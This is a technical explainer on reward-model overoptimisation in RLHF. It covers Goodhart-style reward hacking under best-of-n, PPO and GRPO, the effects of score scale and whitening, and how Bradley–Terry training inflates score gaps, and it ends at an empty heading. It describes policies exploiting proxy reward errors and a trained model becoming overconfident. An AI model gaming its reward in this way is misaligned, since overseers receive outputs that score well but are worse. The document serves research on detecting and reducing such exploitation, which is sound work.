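# How margins, calibration and score scale affect the exploitability of reward models

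## How reward models are trained and how they are overoptimised

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, a score meant to reflect how good a person would find the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models follow instructions and answer helpfully. They train the reward model to reproduce people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The score replaces human judgement, which is too expensive to collect for every response generated during training.

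A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. At first, responses improve as their scores rise, but with enough optimisation the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Many proposed remedies adjust the scores by spreading them out, flattening them, capping them or matching them to how often people agree. Judging these remedies requires knowing where the scores come from and what an optimiser does with them.

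### From comparisons to scores

The training data are comparisons. Each consists of a prompt, the response an annotator preferred (the winner, w) and the one the annotator rejected (the loser, l). To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, derives it from the assumption that every response has a hidden positive strength and wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If the strength is e^r, where r is the score, the probability becomes

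P(w beats l) = σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the score gap. At a gap of 0, each response has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and at a gap of 1.10, the higher-scoring response has a 75% chance. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the comparisons. At a gap of 1.10, this loss is 0.29 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.39 if the annotator chose the other one. Each gap therefore corresponds to a predicted preference rate, and the model is calibrated if annotators' actual choices match those rates.

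Pairwise comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the gaps between responses unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of tax advice is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. The loss does depend on the overall size of the gaps, which is called the score scale. Doubling every score keeps the ranking of the responses the same but increases a gap of 1.10 to 2.20, which raises the implied preference for the higher-scoring response from 75% to 90%.

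### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no retraining, and only the order of the scores matters.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works by many small updates. Developers commonly pair the score with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the reference policy, and maximise

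E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response from the policy π, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of the log of how much more probable they have become. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. (This objective has an exact solution, in which scores appear only after division by β.)

KL divergence is also the usual measure of optimisation pressure, including for best-of-n. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when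 the n samples rarely repeat, so it matters less for long free-form answers than for short ones.

### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take an enormous number of human judgements, because the effects are small and the interesting part of the curve appears only after heavy optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the true reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

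It rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

(The coefficients a and b are α and β in Gao and colleagues' paper, renamed here to avoid a clash with the KL coefficient.) The coefficient a controls the early gain and b the later loss. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at a²/4b when d = a/2b, so halving b doubles the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they later ran n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because its slope at the origin is infinite, which cannot be right. They kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

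The gold score for an individual prompt changes erratically as n grows, and the smooth hump appears only in the average over many prompts. For example, when the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the top-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55.

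If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting on the proxy would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would still rise on average, however strong the selection. With equal variances, it would rise by half as much as the proxy score. A fall in the gold reward therefore needs another kind of error, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length well past the point where it helps.

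Larger proxies did better. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, one value of a fit every proxy size, and only b fell as size increased. More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

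In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so KL divergence can be used to compare runs of one method but not to compare the two methods. Raising the KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold reward and divergence; it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of reward against divergence. They warned that this second result could depend heavily on hyperparameters, and it remains disputed because Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), holds that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given divergence.

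### What later work kept and what it revised

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) applied the same design to openly available models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, and reproduced the main patterns. In most experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With clean labels, they had found overoptimisation hard to see under best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. A perfectly consistent gold annotator may therefore make reward models look more robust than they would be in practice.

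The same rise and fall occurs outside this laboratory setup. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on grade-school mathematics problems, where quality is the share of correct answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for reinforcement learning with rewards from written grading rubrics. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

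Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. A rise followed by a fall is therefore only one of four possible shapes. The true reward can also improve steadily, fall and then rise, or decline from the start, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to its high scores.

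Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a candidate in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a bound on the achievable gain that grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fit nearly as well (R² = 0.990), and a statistical test could not separate the two, though it favoured the square root for larger proxies. Under either form, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data already collected, which is one reason to look for improvements to the scores that need less data.

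### Exploitability, and why cheap checks miss it

Exploitability is the gold reward a developer loses by optimising against a given reward model. It is compared at equal optimisation pressure, meaning the same n for best-of-n or the same KL divergence within one reinforcement learning method. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) formalises this as regret, which is the gap between the policy's gold reward and the best attainable gold reward at a fixed divergence, as a share of the attainable range.

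Nobody can compute that best attainable policy, so Wen and colleagues optimise one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, with the same hyperparameters, and take the ratio of their gains in gold reward. This is sound for best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, however, the same hyperparameters may not move both policies equally far from their starting point, so a reward model with flatter scores could do well only because its policy had not yet moved far. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the area between the proxy and gold curves by the area under the gold curve. This measure depends on the proxy's scores, so unless one normalises them first, rescaling the proxy changes the result even if all the responses stay the same.

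Both measures take a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 model calls per reward model. Loss on held-out comparisons would be a convenient substitute if it gave the same information. Gao and colleagues had guessed that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues report a conflicting case in an appendix. They trained five reward models that differed only in random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Five models is a small sample and their losses differed only slightly, so both findings may hold. Loss may distinguish a poor reward model from a good one but fail to rank models that are nearly equal. Changing only the training loss of a reward model produces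 models that are nearly equal, so validation loss may not be able to rank them.

Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, has a similar weakness. Across the reward models of Wen and colleagues, the rank correlation between accuracy and their gold-reward ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and models of similar accuracy differed widely in how much they were overoptimised. In one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the model with the lowest benchmark score (55.5) produced the best policy under PPO. That policy scored 60.7, while the policy from the model with the highest benchmark score (68.5) scored 59.8. All the policies scored close together, which suggests that a thirteen-point difference on the benchmark had little effect on the policy.

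### Changing the scores

The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Many papers use "reward margin" for the score gap, the difference between two scores that a trained reward model outputs. A margin term is a number that developers put into the training loss so that the winning response must lead by more before the loss becomes small. A larger margin term need not produce a proportionally larger score gap.

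Some changes to the scores cannot affect what an optimiser finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives the wrong scores but ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n against it can never do systematic harm. Doubling the true reward is also harmless under best-of-n, even though it distorts every implied preference probability. But a change that reorders the responses at the top, where selection happens, can alter the coefficients a and b.

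With reinforcement learning, it is easy to confuse a reward model that has fewer errors with one that the policy has optimised less. A policy trained on flatter scores for a fixed number of steps may end with a higher gold reward because the reward model has fewer errors to find, or because the policy stopped before reaching them, as it did under the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' runs. The question for each change to the scores is therefore whether it alters the gold reward that a policy can reach at a given optimisation pressure, or only how quickly the policy gets there.

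## What a change of score scale does to each kind of optimiser

The simplest change to a reward model is to multiply all its scores by the same number. Many remedies for overoptimisation do this as a side effect. Rescaling adds no information about which responses are good, so it cannot correct errors in the ranking. Depending on the optimiser, it may have no effect, or it may turn a mildly optimised policy into a badly overoptimised one.

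### Best-of-n depends only on the order

Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, it returns the same response after a developer passes every score through a strictly increasing function h, one for which h(a) > h(b) whenever a > b. Doubling the scores, cubing them or passing them through an S-shaped logistic curve makes no difference to the output, and so none to the gold reward or the KL divergence. The function can even differ from prompt to prompt, because samples compete only with other responses to the same prompt. (A cap on the scores is not strictly increasing, and it creates ties at the top.)

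This gives an easy check on any new way of training a reward model. If the new model's curve of gold reward against n differs from the old model's by more than sampling noise, the two models must rank some responses differently.

### With a KL penalty, scale and β are interchangeable

A policy trained on E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) has an exact optimum for each prompt:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

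where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To derive it, solve this formula for the score, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. The objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z by the same factor, so the constant cancels. Multiplying every score by c, however, is equivalent to dividing β by c, since exp(cr/β) = exp(r/(β/c)). Two reward models can therefore agree on the ranking of every pair of responses and still lead to different policies, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out.

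The KL coefficient β has the same units as the reward scores, so its value means little unless the scale of the scores is known. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual range, because its reward was a negative mean squared error with a large magnitude. A coefficient of 500 with that reward may constrain the policy no more than a coefficient below 1 does with a reward of smaller magnitude.

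As β falls from infinity towards zero, the optimum moves away from the reference policy along a fixed path. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence along this path gives one curve. Rescaling the scores changes which β corresponds to which point, but the curve stays the same. Temperature scaling calibrates a reward model by dividing all its scores by one fitted number, so it has the same effect.

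A formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows why the curve can turn downwards. With t = 1/β, and g for the gold reward or any other property of a response,

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, e^(tr)) / E_ref[e^(tr)].

The derivative of E_π*[g] with respect to t is the covariance of g and r under the current optimum. Gold reward therefore rises while this covariance is positive, meaning that higher-scoring responses tend to be better among those the policy now produces, and falls when it is negative.

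### A worked example

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so it wrongly gives the rarest and worst response the highest score. The table gives the exact optimum at several values of β, and the gold reward at the same β after doubling all three scores.

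| β | Expected proxy score | KL divergence | Expected gold reward | Expected gold reward with doubled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.110 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.144 | 0.004 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.02 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.322 | 0.12 | 0.079 | −0.202 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.92 | −0.202 | −1.536 |

At β = 1, the weights before normalisation are 0.90, 0.09 × e = 0.245 and 0.01 × e² = 0.074. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061, and a gold reward of 0.201 − 2 × 0.061 = 0.079. Doubling the scores changes the weights to 0.90, 0.09 × e² = 0.665 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.546, which raises the bad response's probability to 0.26 and lowers the gold reward to −0.202. The original scores give the same results at β = 0.5.

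The last column repeats the column beside it, shifted up by one row. Gold reward peaks at 0.089 in both cases, at β ≈ 1.48 with the original scores and β ≈ 2.97 with the doubled ones. The two versions reach identical policies at equal divergence, so doubling the scores does not make the reward model more or less exploitable. Comparing the versions at equal β would be misleading, because doubling would appear to make the reward model far more exploitable at β = 1 and to help slightly at β = 4.

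A change that stretches some gaps more than others can alter the gold reward reached at a given divergence. Suppose the top score rises from 2 to 3 and the other two scores don't change. The ranking is the same, but at the divergence that the original scores reached with β = 1 (about 0.124), the gold reward is now 0.004 instead of 0.079. No choice of β undoes this, because more of the policy's shift in probability now goes to the bad response.

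Best-of-n gives the same results whether the top score is 2, 3 or 4. Its expected gold reward is 3 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ − 2, which peaks at 0.378 for n = 13 and turns negative at n = 40.

### Whitening removes one scale and supplies another

Few training runs use raw scores. Many whiten them, which means subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues work out the effect of whitening in an appendix on scale. Subtracting the mean is approximately a constant shift, which does not change the optimum. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces β with β · s, where s is the standard deviation of the scores under the current policy.

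Whitening removes the reward model's original scale, because doubling the raw scores also doubles s, but dividing by s can still change the optimum. In the three-response example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.34 under the reference policy, so dividing by it roughly triples them. If the developer keeps β = 1 and holds that divisor fixed, the optimum's gold reward drops from 0.079 to −0.86. If the developer instead recomputes the divisor as the policy changes, training settles on a policy under which the scores have a standard deviation of 0.70, which makes the effective β 0.70 and the gold reward 0.019.

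*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses a fixed divisor. It measures the mean and standard deviation of each reward component once, on responses from the starting policy, and keeps those values for the whole run, because statistics recomputed during training shifted quickly in the early stages and made the policy oscillate. A fixed divisor at least keeps the effective β constant, so a sweep over β still traces the original curve when there is a single reward.

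All this assumes that the KL penalty stays outside the division, and in many implementations it does not. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes the standard arrangement for PPO, in which the reward is the score minus the penalty. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), the PPO implementation in TRL, a widely used open-source library, whitens the advantages, which estimate how much better an action turned out than expected. Whitening at this stage divides the score and the penalty by the same number. This leaves their relative weight unchanged, so doubling the raw scores still halves the effective β. Two teams that both report whitening can therefore see the same change of scale affect their training differently.

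### Group normalisation in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an alternative to PPO that draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves A_i unchanged. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analysed the algorithm's stationary policies, leaving out its clipping rule. For large groups, they found an effective penalty of β · σ(π), where σ(π) is the standard deviation of the current policy's scores on that prompt. As the policy concentrates on a few responses, σ(π) shrinks and the penalty weakens, which is a problem if the reward model has wrongly given those responses high scores.

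In Vojnovic and Yun's formula for a question with two possible answers and large groups, the final policy gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small the score gap, because the division removes the gap's size. At β = 0.04, which they report as TRL's default, that minimum is 99.8%. With the same β and a score gap of 0.01, the ordinary KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by only e^0.25 ≈ 1.28, which turns an even split into about 56 to 44. Training a reward model to give nearly equal scores to pairs it cannot separate would therefore hold back the ordinary KL-regularised policy, but not the policy trained with the division.

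In groups of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores tie. Only the order of the scores then matters, so GRPO, like best-of-n, is unaffected by any strictly increasing transformation. In larger groups, the advantages also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

The divisor also differs between prompts. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 2 on another. A nominal β of 0.04 then acts like 0.004 on the first and 0.08 on the second. Unlike a global rescaling, this can change the curve of gold reward against divergence, averaged over prompts. Compared with training on raw scores, the policy moves further on prompts where the reward model's scores differ little between responses. That helps if small gaps are as reliable as large ones, but hurts if they are mostly noise.

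*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size. This is accurate for the reward term alone, since dividing a prompt's gradient by a number only changes the size of one update. But when a KL penalty is outside the division, dividing also changes the balance between reward and penalty.

GRPO also departs from the exponential formula because of its penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that the usual penalty has the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at the stationary point. With large groups, the final policy is π_ref divided by 1 − (r − E[r])/(β · σ(π)). Using the ordinary KL penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation σ(π) restores the exponential form.

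### Adaptive KL targets

Some developers set a target KL divergence and have a controller adjust β during training, a practice that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) traces to early RLHF work by Ziegler and colleagues. The controller raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. A global change of score scale therefore changes β but not the policy. In the worked example, a target of 0.12 leads to β = 1 with the original scores and β = 2 with doubled scores, and the policy is the same.

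The controller cannot compensate for a change in relative gaps. If the top score were stretched to 3, the controller would still find a β that meets the target, but the gold reward would still be close to zero. An adaptive target therefore gives a nearly fair test of two reward models with one run each, provided that the controller holds both runs at the target.

### Soft best-of-n and the best temperature

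Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks sample i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/T), where r_i is the sample's score and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with T fixed, it approaches the KL-regularised optimum with β = T, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Some papers, including *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), instead use β for the inverse temperature, so a larger β means sharper selection. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n is sensitive to scale, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving T.

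Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how to choose the temperature in a model simple enough to solve. A trained regression model draws k predictions from a normal distribution with variance s². A judge scores each prediction by its negative squared distance from a target, but the judge's target may be wrong. Let Δ_T be the distance from the model's average prediction to the true value, and Δ_R the distance to the judge's target, both with their signs. At high temperatures, the error is lowest at

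T = 4s² (1 − 2/k) · C₂/C₁,

with C₁ = 2Δ_TΔ_R + s² and C₂ = C₁ + Δ_R², as long as both are positive. (Halder and Pehlevan state the result for T/(2s²).) Lower temperatures make better use of the judge's information but also follow its mistakes more closely, and the formula balances the two. If the model's average is correct, so that Δ_T = 0, then C₂/C₁ = 1 + Δ_R²/s², and the best temperature rises with the square of the judge's error.

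The formula is an approximation for T well above s², so it is of little use for very accurate judges. Halder and Pehlevan show separately that, with a perfect judge, always taking the top-scoring sample makes the error fall as 1/k².

Halder and Pehlevan also tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct judged them. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate temperature, and giving the judge a more detailed prompt lowered the best temperature. They present this as qualitative support, not as a check of the formula.

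Each optimal temperature corresponds to an optimal score scale. If a reward model works best at T = 3 but the experimenter always uses T = 1, dividing its scores by 3 will improve the results in that setup and make the reward model look better, without correcting any of its errors. Setting T = 3 would produce the same gain.

A robotics study shows how this complicates a comparison. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose 75 candidate actions at a time and scored them with a simulator that had deliberate errors. They divided the scores by the typical spread among candidates before applying the softmax, which made each inverse temperature comparable across types of simulator error. When the simulator exaggerated the arm's response, an inverse temperature of 8 raised the rate of safe task completion from 47.8%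 under ordinary best-of-n to 52.2%, while very soft selection, at 0.5, lost most of the benefit.

Khattar and colleagues then tried new weights for the safety and progress parts of the score. On one group of tasks, soft selection completed 43 of 50 episodes safely with the new weights, against 34 of 50 with the old ones. But they applied the new weights without dividing by the spread, so, as they note, the sharpness of selection changed too. This change in effective temperature could explain some of the difference.

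### Editing a reward also rescales it

The scale analysis of Lamparth and colleagues covers the case where a developer corrects a reward model that favours long answers. The developer measures how strongly the scores depend on length and subtracts that part. This removes the bias, but it usually changes the overall size of the scores as well. At a fixed β, the new policy then differs from the old one because of both the bias correction and the change of scale.

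The size of the effect depends on how the removed term correlates with the rest of the score. Suppose the score is the sum of a length term and a quality term, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the two are uncorrelated, the score has variance 2, and removing length leaves 1. The standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √2, so training at the old β is like training at 1.41β with scores at their original scale. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.73. With a correlation of −0.6, the original variance is only 0.8, so removing the length term increases the spread of the scores and the effective β falls to 0.89β. The same debiasing method can therefore restrain the policy more on one dataset and less on another.

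Lamparth and colleagues propose multiplying the edited scores by a factor α that restores their original root-mean-square size. With β fixed, any remaining change then reflects a shift in what the policy is optimised for, at least as far as root-mean-square size captures scale. They warn that when α is far from 1, the measured drift in another feature, such as the confidence of the answers, can change sign depending on whether the scores are rescaled. Anyone who skips the rescaling should sweep β, or at least report the size of the scores before and after the edit.

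This correction is incomplete because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes their root-mean-square size but not the optimal policy. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before measuring the size would fix this. For whitened training, that is still not enough, because the divisor depends on the policy's own responses rather than on the dataset where the developer measured α. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the spread of scores during training.

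The distinction matters in their main experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. They attribute this to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. But a penalty this large can also account for most of the spread of scores within a group, and GRPO's division by that spread would then shrink the reward model's contribution. The headline result uses a single coefficient, β = 0.02, so it cannot separate the two explanations on its own.

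### Where real training departs from the formula

The exponential formula describes where training would end if it ran to convergence with a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum. Real runs stop earlier. Multiplying both the scores and β by c doesn't move the optimum, but it multiplies every gradient by c, so plain gradient descent takes steps c times as large. The Adam optimiser, which most language-model training uses, cancels most of this effect by rescaling its updates. Scores that differ little between responses also produce small gradients and slow learning, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves.

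In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. In theory, the first round ends at π_ref · exp(r/β) and the second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, so i rounds give the same policy as one round at β/i. The researchers tried this with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. No single value of β matched the resets' trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. The policy with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% for GRPO with a fixed reference. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, however, the figures were 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

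Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that long training within each round leads the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where the proxy is more accurate. In the Pythia run, the proxy's error on the policy's current responses did fall late in each round. The experiment shows that two routes with the same theoretical endpoint can produce policies of very different quality, but not that rescaling alone moves the curve, because resets also take many more gradient steps.

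Çağatan and Akgün found a similar gap when they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. This objective also has an exponential optimum, so in theory the bonus coefficient should govern how strongly the policy optimises the reward, but the learning rate mattered more. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Pythia models rapidly overoptimised at every coefficient tested. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and did about as well without the bonus as with it. Each setting was run with only one random seed, but the contrast between learning rates is large.

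### How to compare reward models fairly

A fair test of exploitability compares reward models at the same n or the same KL divergence. A developer who cannot match the divergence directly can instead train policies against each reward model over a range of β and compare the whole curves. A comparison at one fixed β is not enough, because the result depends on the size of the scores as well as their accuracy. The same applies to soft best-of-n at a fixed temperature.

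The range of β has to suit each reward model. If one model's scores are ten times larger than another's, its useful values of β will be about ten times larger too, so a shared grid may cover only the part of one curve before its peak and only the part of the other after its peak. Expressing β as a multiple of the typical within-prompt spread of scores under the reference policy avoids most of this problem.

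Sweeps are also noisy. Brown and colleagues varied the KL coefficient for PPO and for their own algorithm on two tasks and plotted reward-model score against divergence. The curves were not monotonic even after smoothing, and Brown and colleagues attributed most of the differences between the algorithms to noise. Yet GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred their algorithm's answers at every coefficient tested, though with only 32 prompts per task. Each point on a sweep therefore needs several seeds, and the vertical axis should show gold reward, because policies with similar proxy scores at similar divergence can differ in quality.

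Running both kinds of test helps locate the cause of an improvement. If a new reward model does better at one fixed β but not at matched divergence, the improvement probably comes from its scale. If it does better at matched divergence but has the same best-of-n curve, the relative sizes of its score gaps have probably changed while its ranking has not. An improvement in best-of-n at matched n can come only from a different ranking.

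## Why the Bradley–Terry loss inflates score gaps

Ordinary reward-model training can keep increasing score gaps for as long as it runs. Adjusting β would undo this if every gap grew by the same factor, but gaps grow unevenly, and some of the largest can come from a single mislabelled comparison.

### One label has no finite best gap

For a comparison with score gap g, the loss is −log σ(g) and its derivative is −σ(−g), so gradient descent increases the gap in proportion to σ(−g). This factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.25 at 1.10, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimises the loss. If gradient descent adjusts the gap directly with a step size of 1, the gap reaches 5 after about 150 steps and 10 after about 22,000.

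Disagreement between annotators stops this growth. If m annotators compare the same two responses and k of them prefer the first, the derivative of the total loss is m(σ(g) − k/m). The loss is lowest where this is zero, at g = log(k/(m − k)), the log-odds of the observed preference. The gap is therefore 1.10 whether 3 of 4 annotators prefer the first response or 750 of 1,000 do. If all m annotators agree, the best gap is again infinite.

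When a pair has few labels, they often all agree by chance. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. Three labels on that pair all agree 52% of the time and ten labels 11% of the time, while with a single label no disagreement is possible.

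Reward models are normally trained on single labels. A typical dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with public leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, over 26,000 per chatbot.

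If every response had its own freely adjustable score, the Bradley–Terry loss would have a finite solution only for some datasets. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the exact condition, which Ford gave in 1957. However the responses are divided into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. A dataset containing a response with one win and no losses fails this condition, so it would have no finite solution.

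### The three-armed bandit

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a diverging gap can mislead a policy. They use a three-armed bandit, in which three actions ("arms") with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 take the place of responses. Annotators compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, but arms 1 and 3 only once. They choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so they prefer arm 1 to either other arm with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

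The thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2 put their score gap at about 1, with a standard error of 0.07. Fitting the single comparison between arms 1 and 3 drives their gap to infinity. Arm 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73, in which case arm 3's score falls without limit. If arm 3 wins instead, which happens with probability 0.27, its score rises without limit, and a policy that maximises the score picks an arm worth nothing.

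Expected loss on new comparisons becomes infinite in both cases, because the fitted model treats an uncertain outcome as certain. But the inflated gap harms the policy only in the second case. In the first, arm 1 still ranks highest and the gap steers the policy away from a worthless arm. Loss on held-out comparisons therefore can't show whether the error harms the policy.

Zhu and colleagues' theorem concerns scores that fully minimise the training loss, with a separate score for each arm. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-armed bandit in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores' expected loss exceeds the true scores' by an arbitrarily large amount. Each comparison in this bandit is between arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and between arms 1 and 2 otherwise. Arm 3 appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and it then wins that comparison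 with probability above 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09. As a corollary, with the same probability, a policy optimised without a KL penalty falls short of the best arm by at least 1, the full available reward.

In the construction, arm 3 appears in a smaller share of comparisons as the dataset grows. If the comparison rates stayed fixed, the fitted scores would converge to the true ones, so the theorem applies to datasets that keep a tail of rarely compared cases as they grow. A longer tail makes a harmful error more likely. If ten worthless arms each meet arm 1 once, the probability that at least one of them beats it is 96%.

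### Why this affects exploitability

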